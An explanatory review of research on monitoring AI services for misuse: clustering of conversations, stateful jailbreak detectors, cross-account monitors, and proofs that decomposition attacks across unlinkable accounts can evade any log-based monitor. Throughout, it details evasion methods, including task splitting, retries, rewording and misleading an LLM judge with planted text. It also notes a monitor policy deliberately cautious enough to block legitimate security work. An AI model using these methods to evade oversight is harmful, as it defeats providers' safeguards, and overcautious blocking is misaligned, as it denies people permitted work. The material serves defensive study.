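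Anthropic's *Clio* works this way (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model extracts a few attributes from each conversation, such as its topic or the task the user wants done. The system converts one of these descriptions into an embedding and groups the embeddings with k-means, which assigns each item to the nearest of a chosen number of centre points, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats. Another model then reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and description, so an analyst can look through thousands of clusters without opening the conversations. On 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

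Anthropic used Clio to find abuse that was not visible in any single conversation. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation showed that the accounts were working together, and the company removed them. It also removed accounts reselling access to Claude and a network that used the model for sexually explicit role-play. Tamkin and colleagues report that several of these attempts used formats that simple text matching would have missed. However, the role-play accounts all used an identical prompt structure, so a word-based method might have caught them too.

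Anthropic did not ban anyone based on a cluster alone, because that would also have banned innocent users whose conversations landed in the same cluster. Authorised staff reviewed suspicious clusters by hand. Clio finds patterns across many conversations, so it is no use against a single case of extreme misuse. A summariser can also misread slang or invent details, and it generally has to rely on the purpose a user states. If an abuser describes each request as routine work, the summary may well do the same.

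*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses summaries to monitor a model that operates a computer by clicking and typing. A classifier that scores each interaction separately can't distinguish a click made in a software test from one made for a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The monitor therefore summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens, covering what the user wanted and what happened. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries at once, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern that rates the potential harm and cites specific interactions for a reviewer to check.

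Reviewers compared a sample of the first-level summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% of them accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether harm had occurred. Sumers and colleagues found the quality of the second-level reports harder to measure, but those reports revealed activity that nobody had listed in advance, including attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

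Clio covers many accounts in little depth, while hierarchical summarisation examines one account closely. When a campaign is spread across enough accounts, each one contains almost nothing to summarise. In the distillation campaign against OpenAI, a report on the average account would have covered about four harmless-looking prompts.

### Fingerprints of a model's behaviour

*Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, August 2026) compares how models behave under different instructions, whereas the work described so far compares texts that people send or that models produce. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that turns a general model into a particular product, and thieves can extract one and reuse it elsewhere. The researchers asked whether the owner of a stolen prompt could recognise it from a suspect product's answers alone, even if the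 thief had reworded it.

The owner sends a set of questions to the original product, collects three answers to each, and averages their embeddings. The owner then does the same with the suspect product. Answers to the same question resemble each other whatever the system prompt is, so the raw similarity proves little. The researchers therefore also collected answers under an unrelated prompt from the same field, and subtracted that similarity:

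gap = similarity(original, suspect) − similarity(original, unrelated)

A gap well above zero suggests a copied prompt. The study measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true match scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Across 288,000 responses from four families of models, the average AUC was 0.876 when the original and the suspect ran on the same model, and 0.725 when they ran on different models.

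Paraphrasing the stolen prompt only slightly weakened detection. Even after a complete rewrite, AUC stayed at or above 0.889 on all six benchmarks, because the reworded instructions still made the model do the same things. Changing the style of the answers did far more harm when the answers were short, probably because style makes up most of what an embedding can capture from a short answer. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, AUC fell from 0.978 to 0.547, barely better than guessing. On exam questions from many subjects, it hardly changed, going from 0.855 to 0.863.

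Word counts again scored close to embeddings. On the exam questions, a method that weights words by their rarity scored 0.927 when both products ran on the same model, compared with 0.891 for the embedding. When the products ran on different models, the embedding did better, scoring 0.833 compared with 0.794.

Chen and colleagues describe their method as a way to confirm a suspicion about one product. It would not transfer directly to a stream of traffic, because the owner chooses the questions and asks both products the same ones, whereas an API provider has to take whatever questions its customers send. The subtraction would still help a provider by correcting for a shared subject, and so would pooling weak evidence across questions. A single question gave a positive gap for a copied prompt 78.6% of the time. If the questions were independent, a majority vote over 25 of them would be right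 more than 99.9% of the time, but they aren't quite independent, so the real figure is somewhat lower.

### Innocent users with the same question

Strangers often want the same thing but seldom choose the same thirty words, so a match in meaning is much weaker evidence of a common source than a long match in wording. In the week before a tax deadline, for example, thousands of people ask a chatbot the same few questions in their own words. Hashes and shingles would not match most of these questions, but embeddings put them in one dense cluster that looks like a campaign, with many accounts, similar timing and a single purpose.

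Professional writers also produce reworded copies. *Rewrite the News* (2026) compared 1,037 articles from the news agency STA with about 237,500 from foreign agencies and found reused material in 52% of STA's articles. Most of it was paraphrased or combined from several sources. A monitor for reworded copies would correctly link these articles, but treating them as abuse would be a mistake.

A better embedding model can reduce one part of this problem, which is mistaking a shared topic for a shared meaning. The model that Krishna and colleagues used to check their paraphrases distinguished the two quite well. It gave an average score of 0.76 to pairs of human translations of the same passage, and only 0.09 to random paragraphs from the same book. But no embedding can tell apart two people who mean the same thing, and those cases matter most here.

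*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) formalizes the trade-off between detecting attacks and raising false positives. It studies attacks on image classifiers in which an attacker submits many slightly altered versions of a picture to learn which changes fool the classifier. The defender stores past pictures and flags any new one that is too similar.

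Their simplest model divides the space of possible pictures into cells and flags a picture that lands in the same cell as an earlier one. Legitimate pictures each have a cell of their own, but with probability f, the false positive rate, one strays into another. Let q be the probability that the attacker's change moves a picture from the centre of its cell to outside it. The defender misses an altered copy whenever the original was in its own cell and the change pushed the copy out, which happens with probability at least q(1 − f). Therefore

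detection rate ≤ 1 − q(1 − f)

Suppose one measurement describes each picture, cells are one unit wide, and the attacker's changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a unit. Then q is 0.32, and at a false positive rate of 1% the defender can catch at most 69% of altered copies. If the attacker doubles the size of the changes, the limit drops to 39%. Even with a false positive rate of 10%, the limit would rise only to 44%.

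A second theorem covers defences that use a similarity threshold. Let V be the size of the attacker's change, M the average distance between two legitimate items, and K a number that grows as the defender's representation stretches distances less evenly. The result is equivalent to

detection rate ≤ P(V ≤ K × M / (1 − f))

For realistic monitors, the false positive rate f hardly affects this limit. Raising it from 0.1% to 1% increases the right-hand side of the inequality by less than 1%. The size of V relative to M matters much more. Once the attacker's changes are large compared with the ordinary distance between legitimate items, no threshold can catch most of the altered copies without flagging many legitimate items.

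Hooda and colleagues tested two defences on collections of up to a million images, and every increase in detection brought more false positives. Larger changes to the images made this trade-off worse for the defender, but also meant the attacker learned less from each query about how to fool the classifier.

Text abusers do not always lose something by varying their text. Someone who needs many copies of one scam email can't change its meaning much without ending up with a different email, so V stays small and embeddings have a good chance of linking the copies. But M is also small when many legitimate users write about the same subject, as with the tax questions, and the limit is tighter there. The operators of a distillation campaign want answers on many subjects anyway, so they can make their prompts as different from one another as those of ordinary customers without losing anything.

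## Judging groups of requests: monitors for jailbreaks and agents

Researchers first judged requests in groups to protect image classifiers from attackers who submit slightly altered versions of a picture until one gets the wrong label. These attacks, which Hooda and colleagues later analysed, usually take thousands of queries, most of them nearly identical.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) presents a detector that relies on this repetition. It stores each account's recent pictures as embeddings. When a new picture arrives, the detector finds the 50 most similar ones in the account's history and averages their distances from it. A low average suggests that the account keeps sending variants of one picture. The researchers set the limit so that only 0.1% of ordinary pictures, sent in random order, would have an average below it.

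The detector didn't stop either of two standard attacks, but it flagged both repeatedly. One needed 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections, and the other needed 325,200 and triggered 6,377. Both triggered about one detection per 51 queries, which is close to the maximum rate for a detector that needs 50 earlier pictures. If the service closed an account after each detection, even the attack with fewer queries would use up nearly 300 accounts to produce one mislabelled picture.

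Chen and colleagues then disguised one attack's queries with ordinary image edits, and the attack still triggered at least a hundred detections on average. Heavier edits led to more detections because they made each answer less informative, so the attack needed more queries and the detector had more chances to catch it.

### One memory for all accounts

By switching accounts, an attacker can evade a detector that keeps a separate history for each one. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an attacker switched accounts after every ban and got answers to 322 of 328 queries, enough to finish the attack. Comparing each picture with every account's history would prevent this, but with a million pictures stored, the 2019 detector would take about 12 seconds per picture, while the classifier itself takes 50 milliseconds.

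Their own detector, Blacklight, compares fingerprints instead. It rounds the pixel values to coarse steps, which erases tiny changes, and lays them out in one long row. It cuts the row into overlapping segments, like shingles. It then hashes each segment and keeps the 50 highest hashes as the picture's fingerprint. If more than 25 of them match those of any earlier picture, from any account, Blacklight rejects the query. For small pictures, this takes 4 to 8 milliseconds with a million fingerprints stored.

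Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against eight attacks on four image classifiers. It detected every attack, seven of them after an average of two to eight queries, and none succeeded within 100,000 queries. Blacklight rejects queries but leaves accounts open, so an innocent user whose query is wrongly flagged loses one answer.

Blacklight's false positive rate depended on the traffic. It was below 0.1% on the four standard test collections, 0.37% on photographs that shared a search keyword, and 1.74% on frames from videos of celebrities. A common image hash, designed to recognise altered copies, flagged 67% of the video frames. Blacklight flagged fewer because it requires a much closer match, but this works only as long as attackers need nearly identical queries.

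In these tests, attackers did need to send closely similar pictures. Those who knew Blacklight's exact settings could get individual queries past it, but only by altering the pictures so much that the classifier's answers no longer helped them. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that later attacks have evaded detectors of this kind, including Blacklight. The paper adds a second signal, which is how the classifier's confidence scores change over a series of queries.

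*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues against comparing queries in pairs. The results are unstable because two innocent pictures can happen to look alike, and an attacker who knows there is a similarity threshold can try to keep every pair below it. Judging the whole history as a group is harder to defeat because many weak resemblances can count together, even when no single pair is similar enough to be flagged.

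### Why text is harder

Blacklight also worked on text in a small test. Li and colleagues adapted it to a film review classifier and ran three attacks, which needed on average between about 540 and 4,600 queries to succeed. Blacklight detected each attack at the second query, with a false positive rate of 0.49%. But these attacks resembled the image attacks, because each started from one review and searched for a slightly altered version that the classifier would mislabel.

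Some jailbreak attacks on language models work the same way. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) describes methods that repeatedly make small changes to a rejected prompt and resubmit it. A monitor that looks for similar prompts has a good chance of detecting them. But a jailbreaker can use any prompt that works, including one with entirely different wording, while an image attacker's final image must still look like the original.

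Decomposition widens the difference further. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the fragments of one harmful plan may have almost no similarity in an ordinary embedding, while requests from innocent users who share a topic look closely related. Lowering the similarity threshold enough to connect the fragments would connect most of the innocent users first.

Their system therefore runs two embedding models. They trained the first on thousands of harmful goals, each split into fragments, to place fragments of the same goal close together. But a model trained this way also tends to group innocent people with attackers. The second, an ordinary unmodified model, keeps the system from flagging requests that merely share a topic.

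Sun and colleagues tested this on a simulated stream of requests with no account information. The system caught more than 76% of harmful goals, none of which had appeared in its training data, and flagged fewer than 0.2% of innocent requests. This is a strong result because the researchers kept only attacks whose fragments each passed as safe and whose combined answers were fully harmful. A rate of 0.2% would still mean 2,000 false alarms per million innocent requests.

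### A monitor that reads across accounts

Brown and colleagues keep an ordinary embedding model and add a suspicion score for every request and a language model that reads the most suspicious clusters. To test this monitor, they built an attack like the one Anthropic had disclosed, in which a coordinating program gives small tasks to agents in separate accounts. The model running the program could solve none of the test's security exercises alone, but it solved about 37% of them with help from a stronger model that never received the full task. At modest false positive rates, a stateless monitor caught nearly every attack that was split within one conversation, but only about 20% of these distributed attacks.

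The new monitor starts with the stateless one. A small language model gives each request, together with the conversation so far, a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The monitor then converts the same text into an embedding, e, and compares it with the average point, or centre, of each existing cluster, c₁, c₂ and so on. The routing rule picks the cluster with the largest dot product:

j* = the j for which e · cⱼ is largest

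If the embeddings all have length 1, this picks the cluster whose centre has the highest cosine similarity to the request. If the largest value is below a routing threshold, τ, the monitor starts a new cluster with the request's embedding as its centre. Otherwise, it adds the request to cluster j* and shifts that cluster's centre slightly towards the request's embedding. The monitor merges two clusters when requests keep matching both.

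Each cluster keeps a list of its suspicious entries. The monitor removes exact copies from the list by comparing hashes, and sorts the rest by suspicion score. A request then goes to the second language model, which Brown and colleagues call the cross-context monitor, in either of two cases:

- The request has a high suspicion score of its own, though too low for an outright refusal.
- Its cluster holds at least k entries above a minimum score, and the k highest scores add up to more than a set total.

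Under the second rule, several moderately suspicious requests can together trigger a review that none would have triggered alone. Everything else passes without further checks.

Brown and colleagues give the cost of one request as

T = O(1) + O(dM + M log M) + qC

where O(...) means that the cost grows in proportion to what is in the brackets. The O(1) is the suspicion score, which costs about the same however much traffic the monitor has stored. M is the number of clusters and d the length of an embedding, so dM covers the comparisons with the centres, and M log M covers sorting the results. C is the cost of a review by the second language model, and q is 1 if the request goes to review and 0 if it doesn't.

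For a service with a million stored requests in 5,000 clusters and embeddings of 1,000 numbers, comparing a new request with the cluster centres takes 5 million multiplications. Comparing it with every stored request would take a billion, and regrouping everything from scratch would take around a quadrillion, because it requires comparing all pairs. A high routing threshold reduces this advantage because more requests start their own clusters. A low threshold produces fewer clusters but puts more unrelated requests in the same one.

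### Five invented requests

Suppose the routing threshold is 0.80. A request goes to review if its own score is 0.70 or more, or if its cluster has three entries that each score at least 0.30 and add up to more than 1.20. The table shows five requests from five accounts. Three belong to one campaign against a company, and the other two are innocent.

| Request | Suspicion score | Similarity to nearest centre | Cluster | Three highest scores in the cluster, added up |
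|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List the machines on an office network | 0.35 | none yet | opens A | 0.35 |
| 2. Fix the layout of a web page | 0.02 | 0.31 | opens B | 0.02 |
| 3. Check which of these logins still work | 0.50 | 0.84 | joins A | 0.85 |
| 4. Plan the network for a new office | 0.10 | 0.82 | joins A | 0.95 |
| 5. Copy all records from a customer database | 0.45 | 0.81 | joins A | 1.30 |

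A stateless monitor with a threshold of 0.70 would let all five requests through. Here, the fifth request brings the total for cluster A to 1.30, from three entries that each score at least 0.30, and the second language model receives those entries together. It can then detect that someone is mapping a network, testing logins and copying data, and refuse the fifth request, although the first two steps of the campaign have already happened.

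The method can penalize innocent people for what strangers have asked. The sender of the fourth request is innocent but shares a cluster with the campaign. If this person asks a follow-up question after the fifth request, it will land in a cluster whose total is already over the limit, so it will go to review too. The review will delay the answer and may lead to a refusal.

Much therefore depends on the second language model's instructions, which Brown and colleagues published in full. The model receives a summary of the cluster and its entries, listed from most to least suspicious, each with a score and a session number. It must treat all of this text as untrusted data and never follow commands inside it. It must first decide whether the evidence comes from one session or several, and it should give more weight to repetition across sessions than within one. It must not refuse a request merely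 because the text mentions vulnerabilities, security competitions or software patches.

Emphasizing separate sessions makes sense for distributed attacks, but innocent professionals also work in many sessions. Ten employees of a security firm who test a client's systems with the firm's permission will produce moderately suspicious requests under ten session numbers. According to the instructions, the policy is deliberately cautious and can block legitimate defensive work.

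### Results on agent traffic

Brown and colleagues hid their distributed attacks in recorded traffic from coding agents and web chats. They used exercises from security benchmarks in place of real crimes and instructed both monitors to refuse them while allowing ordinary software and defensive work. Both monitors used the same small language model and safety instructions, so the comparison isolates the effect of memory and cluster review fairly well.

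| Benign conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | stateless | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | stateless | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | stateful, looser thresholds | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | stateless, looser threshold | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The stateful monitor did better in every comparison, but the gap is modest. The experiment used 50 attack tasks, each replayed against five samples of benign traffic, so the difference between 65.8% and 55% is about five campaigns in 50. The last two rows may matter most to a provider willing to accept more false alarms, because the stateless monitor had to disrupt twice as many innocent conversations as the stateful one to catch 85% of campaigns.

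The stateful monitor also shortened the time to detection, measured as the number of harmful steps before the first refusal. With the looser thresholds and 100 benign conversations per attack conversation, it took 25.4 steps, compared with 37.2 for a stateless monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. A missed campaign is counted at the full length of the attack, so some of the improvement comes from missing fewer campaigns rather than recognising them sooner.

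Earlier detection can prevent damage. In a separate test, a stateless monitor typically caught attacks contained in one conversation while the attacker was still gaining access, but distributed attacks could complete almost the whole break-in before being caught.

Around 99% of requests took little longer than with the stateless monitor, because they needed only a score and a comparison with cluster centres. The remaining 1% had to wait while the second language model read the evidence. The memory for clusters grew in proportion to their number.

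Brown and colleagues say that the advantage over a stateless monitor narrows as benign traffic grows very large. Their largest test had 100 benign conversations for each attack conversation, and the ratio on a commercial service is probably far higher. A provider could restore roughly the tested ratio by first filtering out clearly innocent traffic, but any attack the filter misclassified as innocent would never reach a cluster.

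### Two months of attacks on the monitor

The monitor took its final form over two months, while six people attacked successive versions of it. Unlike a real abuser, they could see its scores and clusters and clear its memory whenever they wanted to start over.

The exercise exposed two main failures. First, differences in vocabulary could split one campaign between neighbouring clusters and delay the review. In the invented stream, if the fifth request had a similarity of 0.78, it would have opened a third cluster and left cluster A at 0.95, below the limit. Brown and colleagues responded by matching each request to a set of related clusters, so that evidence split between them can be counted together.

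The second failure hurt innocent users, because ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory too long and kept causing false alarms. The researchers now use hashes to remove exact copies, rank the remaining entries by suspicion and send only the top ones to the second language model. This reduces the influence of borderline requests, but a firm that sends many slightly different versions of one mildly suspicious template can still fill a list by itself, because the hashes don't match near-copies.

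A language model judge also has a weakness that a simple count of copies doesn't, because it reads text written by the attacker. Some participants planted false information in their requests to mislead it. Although the monitor was instructed to distrust everything in the evidence, it caught this in only 528 of 644 sessions (82%). It caught all 29 sessions in which participants split up a task within one conversation.

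The monitor helped against ordinary jailbreaks, which surprised the researchers because they hadn't designed it for them. Participants reused their jailbreaks across user IDs, so the second language model could compare several versions of an attack, when the latest one alone might have looked like routine code review. The chance of a refusal rose as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, it rose over the first few thousand tokens and then levelled off, so a longer conversation could not replace evidence from other sessions.

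*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) found that judging clusters of similar queries cut the success rate of one automated jailbreak search from 77% to 0% and of another from 80% to 9%. It also found that attackers who adapted to this defence succeeded again.

### Learning from a few observed jailbreaks

A provider may still have a record of a jailbreak that got past its monitor, and can use it to improve the monitor. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), a project led by researchers at Anthropic, tested how much a defender could learn from a single example. The researchers had a language model summarise the strategy behind an observed jailbreak and write new prompts in the same style for other harmful goals. With 1,000 attempts per strategy, the defender produces many of the near-duplicates before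 an attacker does.

The researchers used these prompts in five defences and tested the defences against six jailbreak strategies on three language models. They also tested altered versions of each strategy that the defences hadn't encountered. The best defence retrained a classifier that screens prompts before they reach the model. Given one example of each strategy, it cut the attacks' success rate more than 240-fold for the same strategies and more than 15-fold for the altered versions.

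Most of this came from the generated prompts. Averaged over both kinds of test, attacks succeeded 12% of the time against a classifier retrained only on the observed examples, and about 1.3% of the time when it was also trained on the full set of generated prompts. Another defence used a language model to write text patterns that matched the known jailbreaks. This defence also did well on strategies for which it had examples, but much worse on altered versions, as one would expect from a method that matches wording.

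The retrained classifier refused only slightly more innocent requests than before. The increase may be larger on other chats, because Peng and colleagues took the innocent requests for training and testing from the same collection. They also say the approach requires that the provider notice new jailbreaks quickly and that the harm build up over many uses. A fix that comes after the first successful jailbreak is too late if a single answer can do serious damage.

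The security company Sangfor has since put this kind of response into production. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe its system, which retrains a small safety classifier whenever staff confirm a new threat. Each round adds about 4,000 generated examples, half of them harmless. An update takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of staff time, compared with a few days to a couple of weeks for the earlier manual process. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over.

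Ming and colleagues' system looks for harmful topics that nobody has listed by finding conversations unusually far from its training data. This reverses the 2019 image test by Chen, Carlini and Wagner, which looked for pictures unusually close to earlier ones. The system measures each conversation's average distance from its 10 nearest neighbours in the training data, keeps the outliers and groups them. Staff review clusters with at least 30 members and decide whether each is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in traffic or noise. A campaign whose variation keeps its clusters below 30 members would not reach staff this way.

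New jailbreak techniques vary too much for Sangfor to rely on automatic detection, so its staff collect examples from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) automates part of that search. Its system regularly searches for newly published jailbreak datasets and papers, for example weekly or monthly, and adds them to the material it consults. This search can pick up published techniques quickly, but it won't find those that abusers keep private.

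Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had released on 9 June. By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more innocent requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic also announced a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

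Not every report justifies such a downside, so Anthropic has drafted a five-level severity scale for jailbreaks related to hacking. Ratings depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that only unlocks what widely available tools can already do gets the lowest rating.

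Another problem with a defence that learns during an attack is that the attacker supplies much of its training data. Hundreds of slightly different versions of one prompt can pull the defence too far in one direction. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks* deals with this by weakening any update that closely resembles earlier ones, so the hundredth near-duplicate changes the defence much less than the first.

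All these systems recognise a jailbreak by its resemblance to known examples or its distance from ordinary traffic. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) notes that detectors can become much less accurate as attack strategies change, and describes an alternative that Piet and colleagues proposed in 2025. Their monitor tests whether a suspected jailbreak makes the model answer prompts already known to be harmful. Rewording a jailbreak evades this test only if the new version no longer works on those prompts. The test suits jailbreaks that work for many requests, but could miss one that works only for a single narrow task.

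## What the request log alone cannot show

Most variation leaves a monitor something to match, because every copy of an item still does the same job. Decomposition can remove that too, by splitting a project into requests that each do a different job. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the harmless example of someone building a robot who asks separate questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. Only the robot connects the questions, and none of them has to mention it. A harmful project split up like this may contain no duplicates, so a better similarity measure would not help detect it.

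*LLM Censorship* (2023) pointed out that a user could obtain permitted outputs from a model in separate conversations and combine them into a forbidden one. It argued that filtering outputs could not guarantee safety without severely limiting the model's usefulness, and recommended ordinary security measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

Decomposition is much easier to detect when all the pieces pass through one conversation than when they come from accounts that the provider can't connect. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on transcripts of agents at work. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on decomposed tasks, but they often raised their first alarm before the agent had done anything harmful or after it had finished.

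### Two worlds with the same log

Suppose a harmful task requires three pieces, A, B and C. Each is harmless alone, and ordinary people ask for each of them. One morning, three new accounts each request a different piece. Sun, Zhao and colleagues proved in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) that in this case the log may not contain the information a monitor needs.

The provider's log is the same whether a single actor controls all three accounts and combines the answers on a private computer, or three strangers use the answers for their own purposes and nobody ever has all three. In both cases, it contains the same texts from the same accounts at the same times.

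The monitor's decision about A depends only on the log so far and perhaps on a random draw, so it's the same in both worlds. The logs therefore still match when B and then C arrive, and those decisions are the same too. If the monitor allows all three requests, it lets the single actor complete the task. If it blocks one, it may be refusing an unrelated user who did nothing wrong. Embeddings, summaries and suspicion scores don't help, because the monitor computes them from the same log. Reading the model's draft answers wouldn't show who will combine them either.

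The argument rests on the assumptions that the service refuses the complete task, that the attacker's own model can't do it unaided, and that each piece is acceptable on its own. It also depends on the attacker being able to use accounts that the provider can't link and to combine the answers out of the provider's sight. The last assumption is that innocent users request the same pieces in ways that look no different from the attacker's.

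Real attackers don't always meet these conditions. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the previously mentioned operation against thirty targets made several requests per second at its peak, and its sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Unconnected users would probably not have produced that log.

### Who else asks for the pieces

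A defender's options depend on how many innocent people want each piece. Suppose that, besides the attacker, 10 strangers ask for A, 20 for B and 30 for C. A defender who recognises every piece perfectly can stop the attack by refusing everyone who asks for A, which blocks 10 of the 60 innocent requests, or 17%. The defender could also do this only some of the time, at random, but then the attack would succeed the rest of the time. Sun and colleagues prove that if the attacker gets one attempt at each piece, the lowest possible success rate is

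attack success = 1 − B / D

where B is the average number of innocent requests blocked and D is the number of innocent requests for the least popular piece. (With several tasks to protect, D is the sum over all of them.) If the defender may block only 1% of the 60 innocent requests, B is 0.6 and the attack succeeds 94% of the time.

This formula holds when the attacker's request for A looks like everyone else's. A defender can do much better if the innocent requests come from persistent, recognisable groups. For example, if one company has asked for A every week for a year, the provider can keep allowing its requests and refuse A to accounts it has never seen before. The company's first request may have been refused, but one refusal in a year of weekly requests does little harm. If the innocent requests come from students who signed up this week, the provider can't pick out the attacker by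 looking for new accounts, and the formula applies again.

Sun and colleagues measured this difference for a defender with perfect recognition. Stopping every attack meant blocking about 0.8% of innocent requests when the innocent requests for each piece came from one stable group of users, and 17.5% when every innocent user was new. In simulated groupings between these extremes, the median attack success was 80% when the defender blocked 1% of innocent requests. Public data doesn't show where real traffic would fall.

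Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, derives a related limit for distillation campaigns. Suppose that in a share π of weeks, some group of ordinary users behaves exactly as the campaign would, and that the provider accepts false alarms in a share α of weeks. A monitor that uses only the queries can detect the campaign at most α/π of the time. If such a group appears one week in five and the provider accepts a false alarm one week in a hundred, the limit is 5%.

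Khilar's monitor caught campaigns built from published question sets in 86 to 100% of test weeks, with about 2% false alarms. Those campaigns made up at least 14% of the monitored accounts. When their share was 2.5% or less, no detector combined good detection with an acceptable false alarm rate. One of the detectors also raised an alarm in about 80% of the weeks when an innocent group ran a standard maths test from several accounts.

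### Why retries matter

An attacker whose request is blocked can try again. If each attempt at a piece passes with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of R attempts passes is

1 − (1 − r)^R

With r = 0.3, a single attempt usually fails, but the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. If an attacker needs three pieces, the chances multiply. One attempt at each piece gets all three 2.7% of the time, and ten attempts at each get all three 92% of the time.

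Blocking 70% of requests for a piece would already be intolerable for the innocent people who need it, but would only slow down a persistent attacker. Stopping the attacker requires blocking at least one piece every time, which means refusing it to everyone whose requests look the same.

Retries also undo much of the advantage of recognisable groups. In the calculation with stable groups, a defender allowed to block 1% of innocent requests could stop every attack on the first attempt. With two attempts per piece, 37% of attacks succeeded, and with sixteen, 92%. This is partly because innocent users also retry, and one person refused sixteen times counts as sixteen blocked requests. If the defender's limit applied to people who never got an answer, retries would not change the result.

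Attackers also learn from each decision what gets through, while the defender never finds out whether a block was justified. In simulations, attackers who learned only from these decisions typically succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for attackers who never changed their approach.

### Ten policies and two limits

Sun and colleagues tested the argument on 91 synthetic programming tasks made up of 365 pieces. They also collected 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces. Language models wrote these requests, and the researchers kept only those whose answers passed the same automatic tests as the answers to the attacker's requests. They rotated which of the matching requests belonged to the attacker, so that no monitor could pick out the attacker's requests by their writing style.

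A policy could wrongly block at most 1% of the matched innocent requests and 0.5% of ordinary, unrelated ones. The researchers used some tasks to train the monitors and set thresholds, and kept 21 for the main test. The ten policies were eight monitors, no defence at all, and a privileged policy that used advance knowledge of exactly which pieces each request would supply. The table shows the results with one attempt per piece. Its last row, which is not one of the ten policies, shows for reference the results for a defender who also knows who will combine the answers.

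| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matched innocent requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Four of the monitors | 100% | 0% |
| Running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Classifier based on wording | 94.6% | 1.3% |
| Language model given task descriptions | 94.4% | 1.4% |
| Matching requests to known pieces | 93.9% | 1.4% |
| Exact knowledge of the pieces | 0% | 22.3% |
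| Knowledge of who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

Only the running-summary monitor stopped any attacks while staying within both limits, and it stopped about one in 42. A monitor given the exact pieces could stop every attack, but only by blocking more than a fifth of the matched innocent requests.

Two monitors did better in another part of the test, holding attack success to about 9% and 0% while staying within the limits. One retry raised both figures to almost 99%. On 23 further tasks, of kinds no monitor had encountered, every policy within the limits let at least 99% of attacks through on the first attempt.

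The failure of the eight monitors is weaker evidence than it seems. Four of them relied on a small language model that read only the first 400 characters of each request, and in nearly all the innocent requests those characters were background text that came before the question. The policy with exact knowledge did not have this limitation, so its 22.3% is better evidence about the underlying problem.

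A provider might still find that acceptable. In one of the traffic mixes, only 0.061% of innocent requests asked for any of the protected pieces. Blocking a quarter of those, as the policy with exact knowledge did on the 23 further tasks, would affect about 0.016% of all innocent requests. Sun and colleagues object to this way of counting because adding unrelated traffic lowers the percentage without helping anyone who was refused. People whose work requires those pieces would still have a quarter of their requests for them refused.

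### Why TwinGate did better

*TwinGate*, published in April 2026 with the same lead author, reported much better results. Its system caught about three quarters of harmful goals with few false alarms. In one test, it let through an average of 1.65 requests before first intervening. Attackers who knew exactly how it worked succeeded at most 18% of the time, and further attempts barely helped them.

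TwinGate doesn't distinguish between one person sending both A and B and two people sending one each, though. If A arrives first and passes, TwinGate's trained embedding model places B close to A, as part of the same harmful goal, and the system blocks B. It would also block B if a stranger had sent it. The false positive rate was low because the test included hardly any such strangers. Its innocent requests came from general collections of instructions and from innocent projects split into pieces. The researchers did not add innocent requests matched to the attackers' pieces, whereas the August study added 11,393.

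The two studies also treat failed attempts differently. TwinGate stores them, so each failure gives it another example of the goal and makes later pieces easier to recognise. The retry formula assumes that earlier failures don't affect later attempts, which is too pessimistic if the monitor can connect them and about right if it can't.

One of the August study's eight monitors was an adapted version of TwinGate, but this was not a fair test of the original. The adaptation read less than 5% of a typical request. Even after the researchers fixed this, the adaptation blocked nothing within the limits, because almost every request closely resembled an earlier one.

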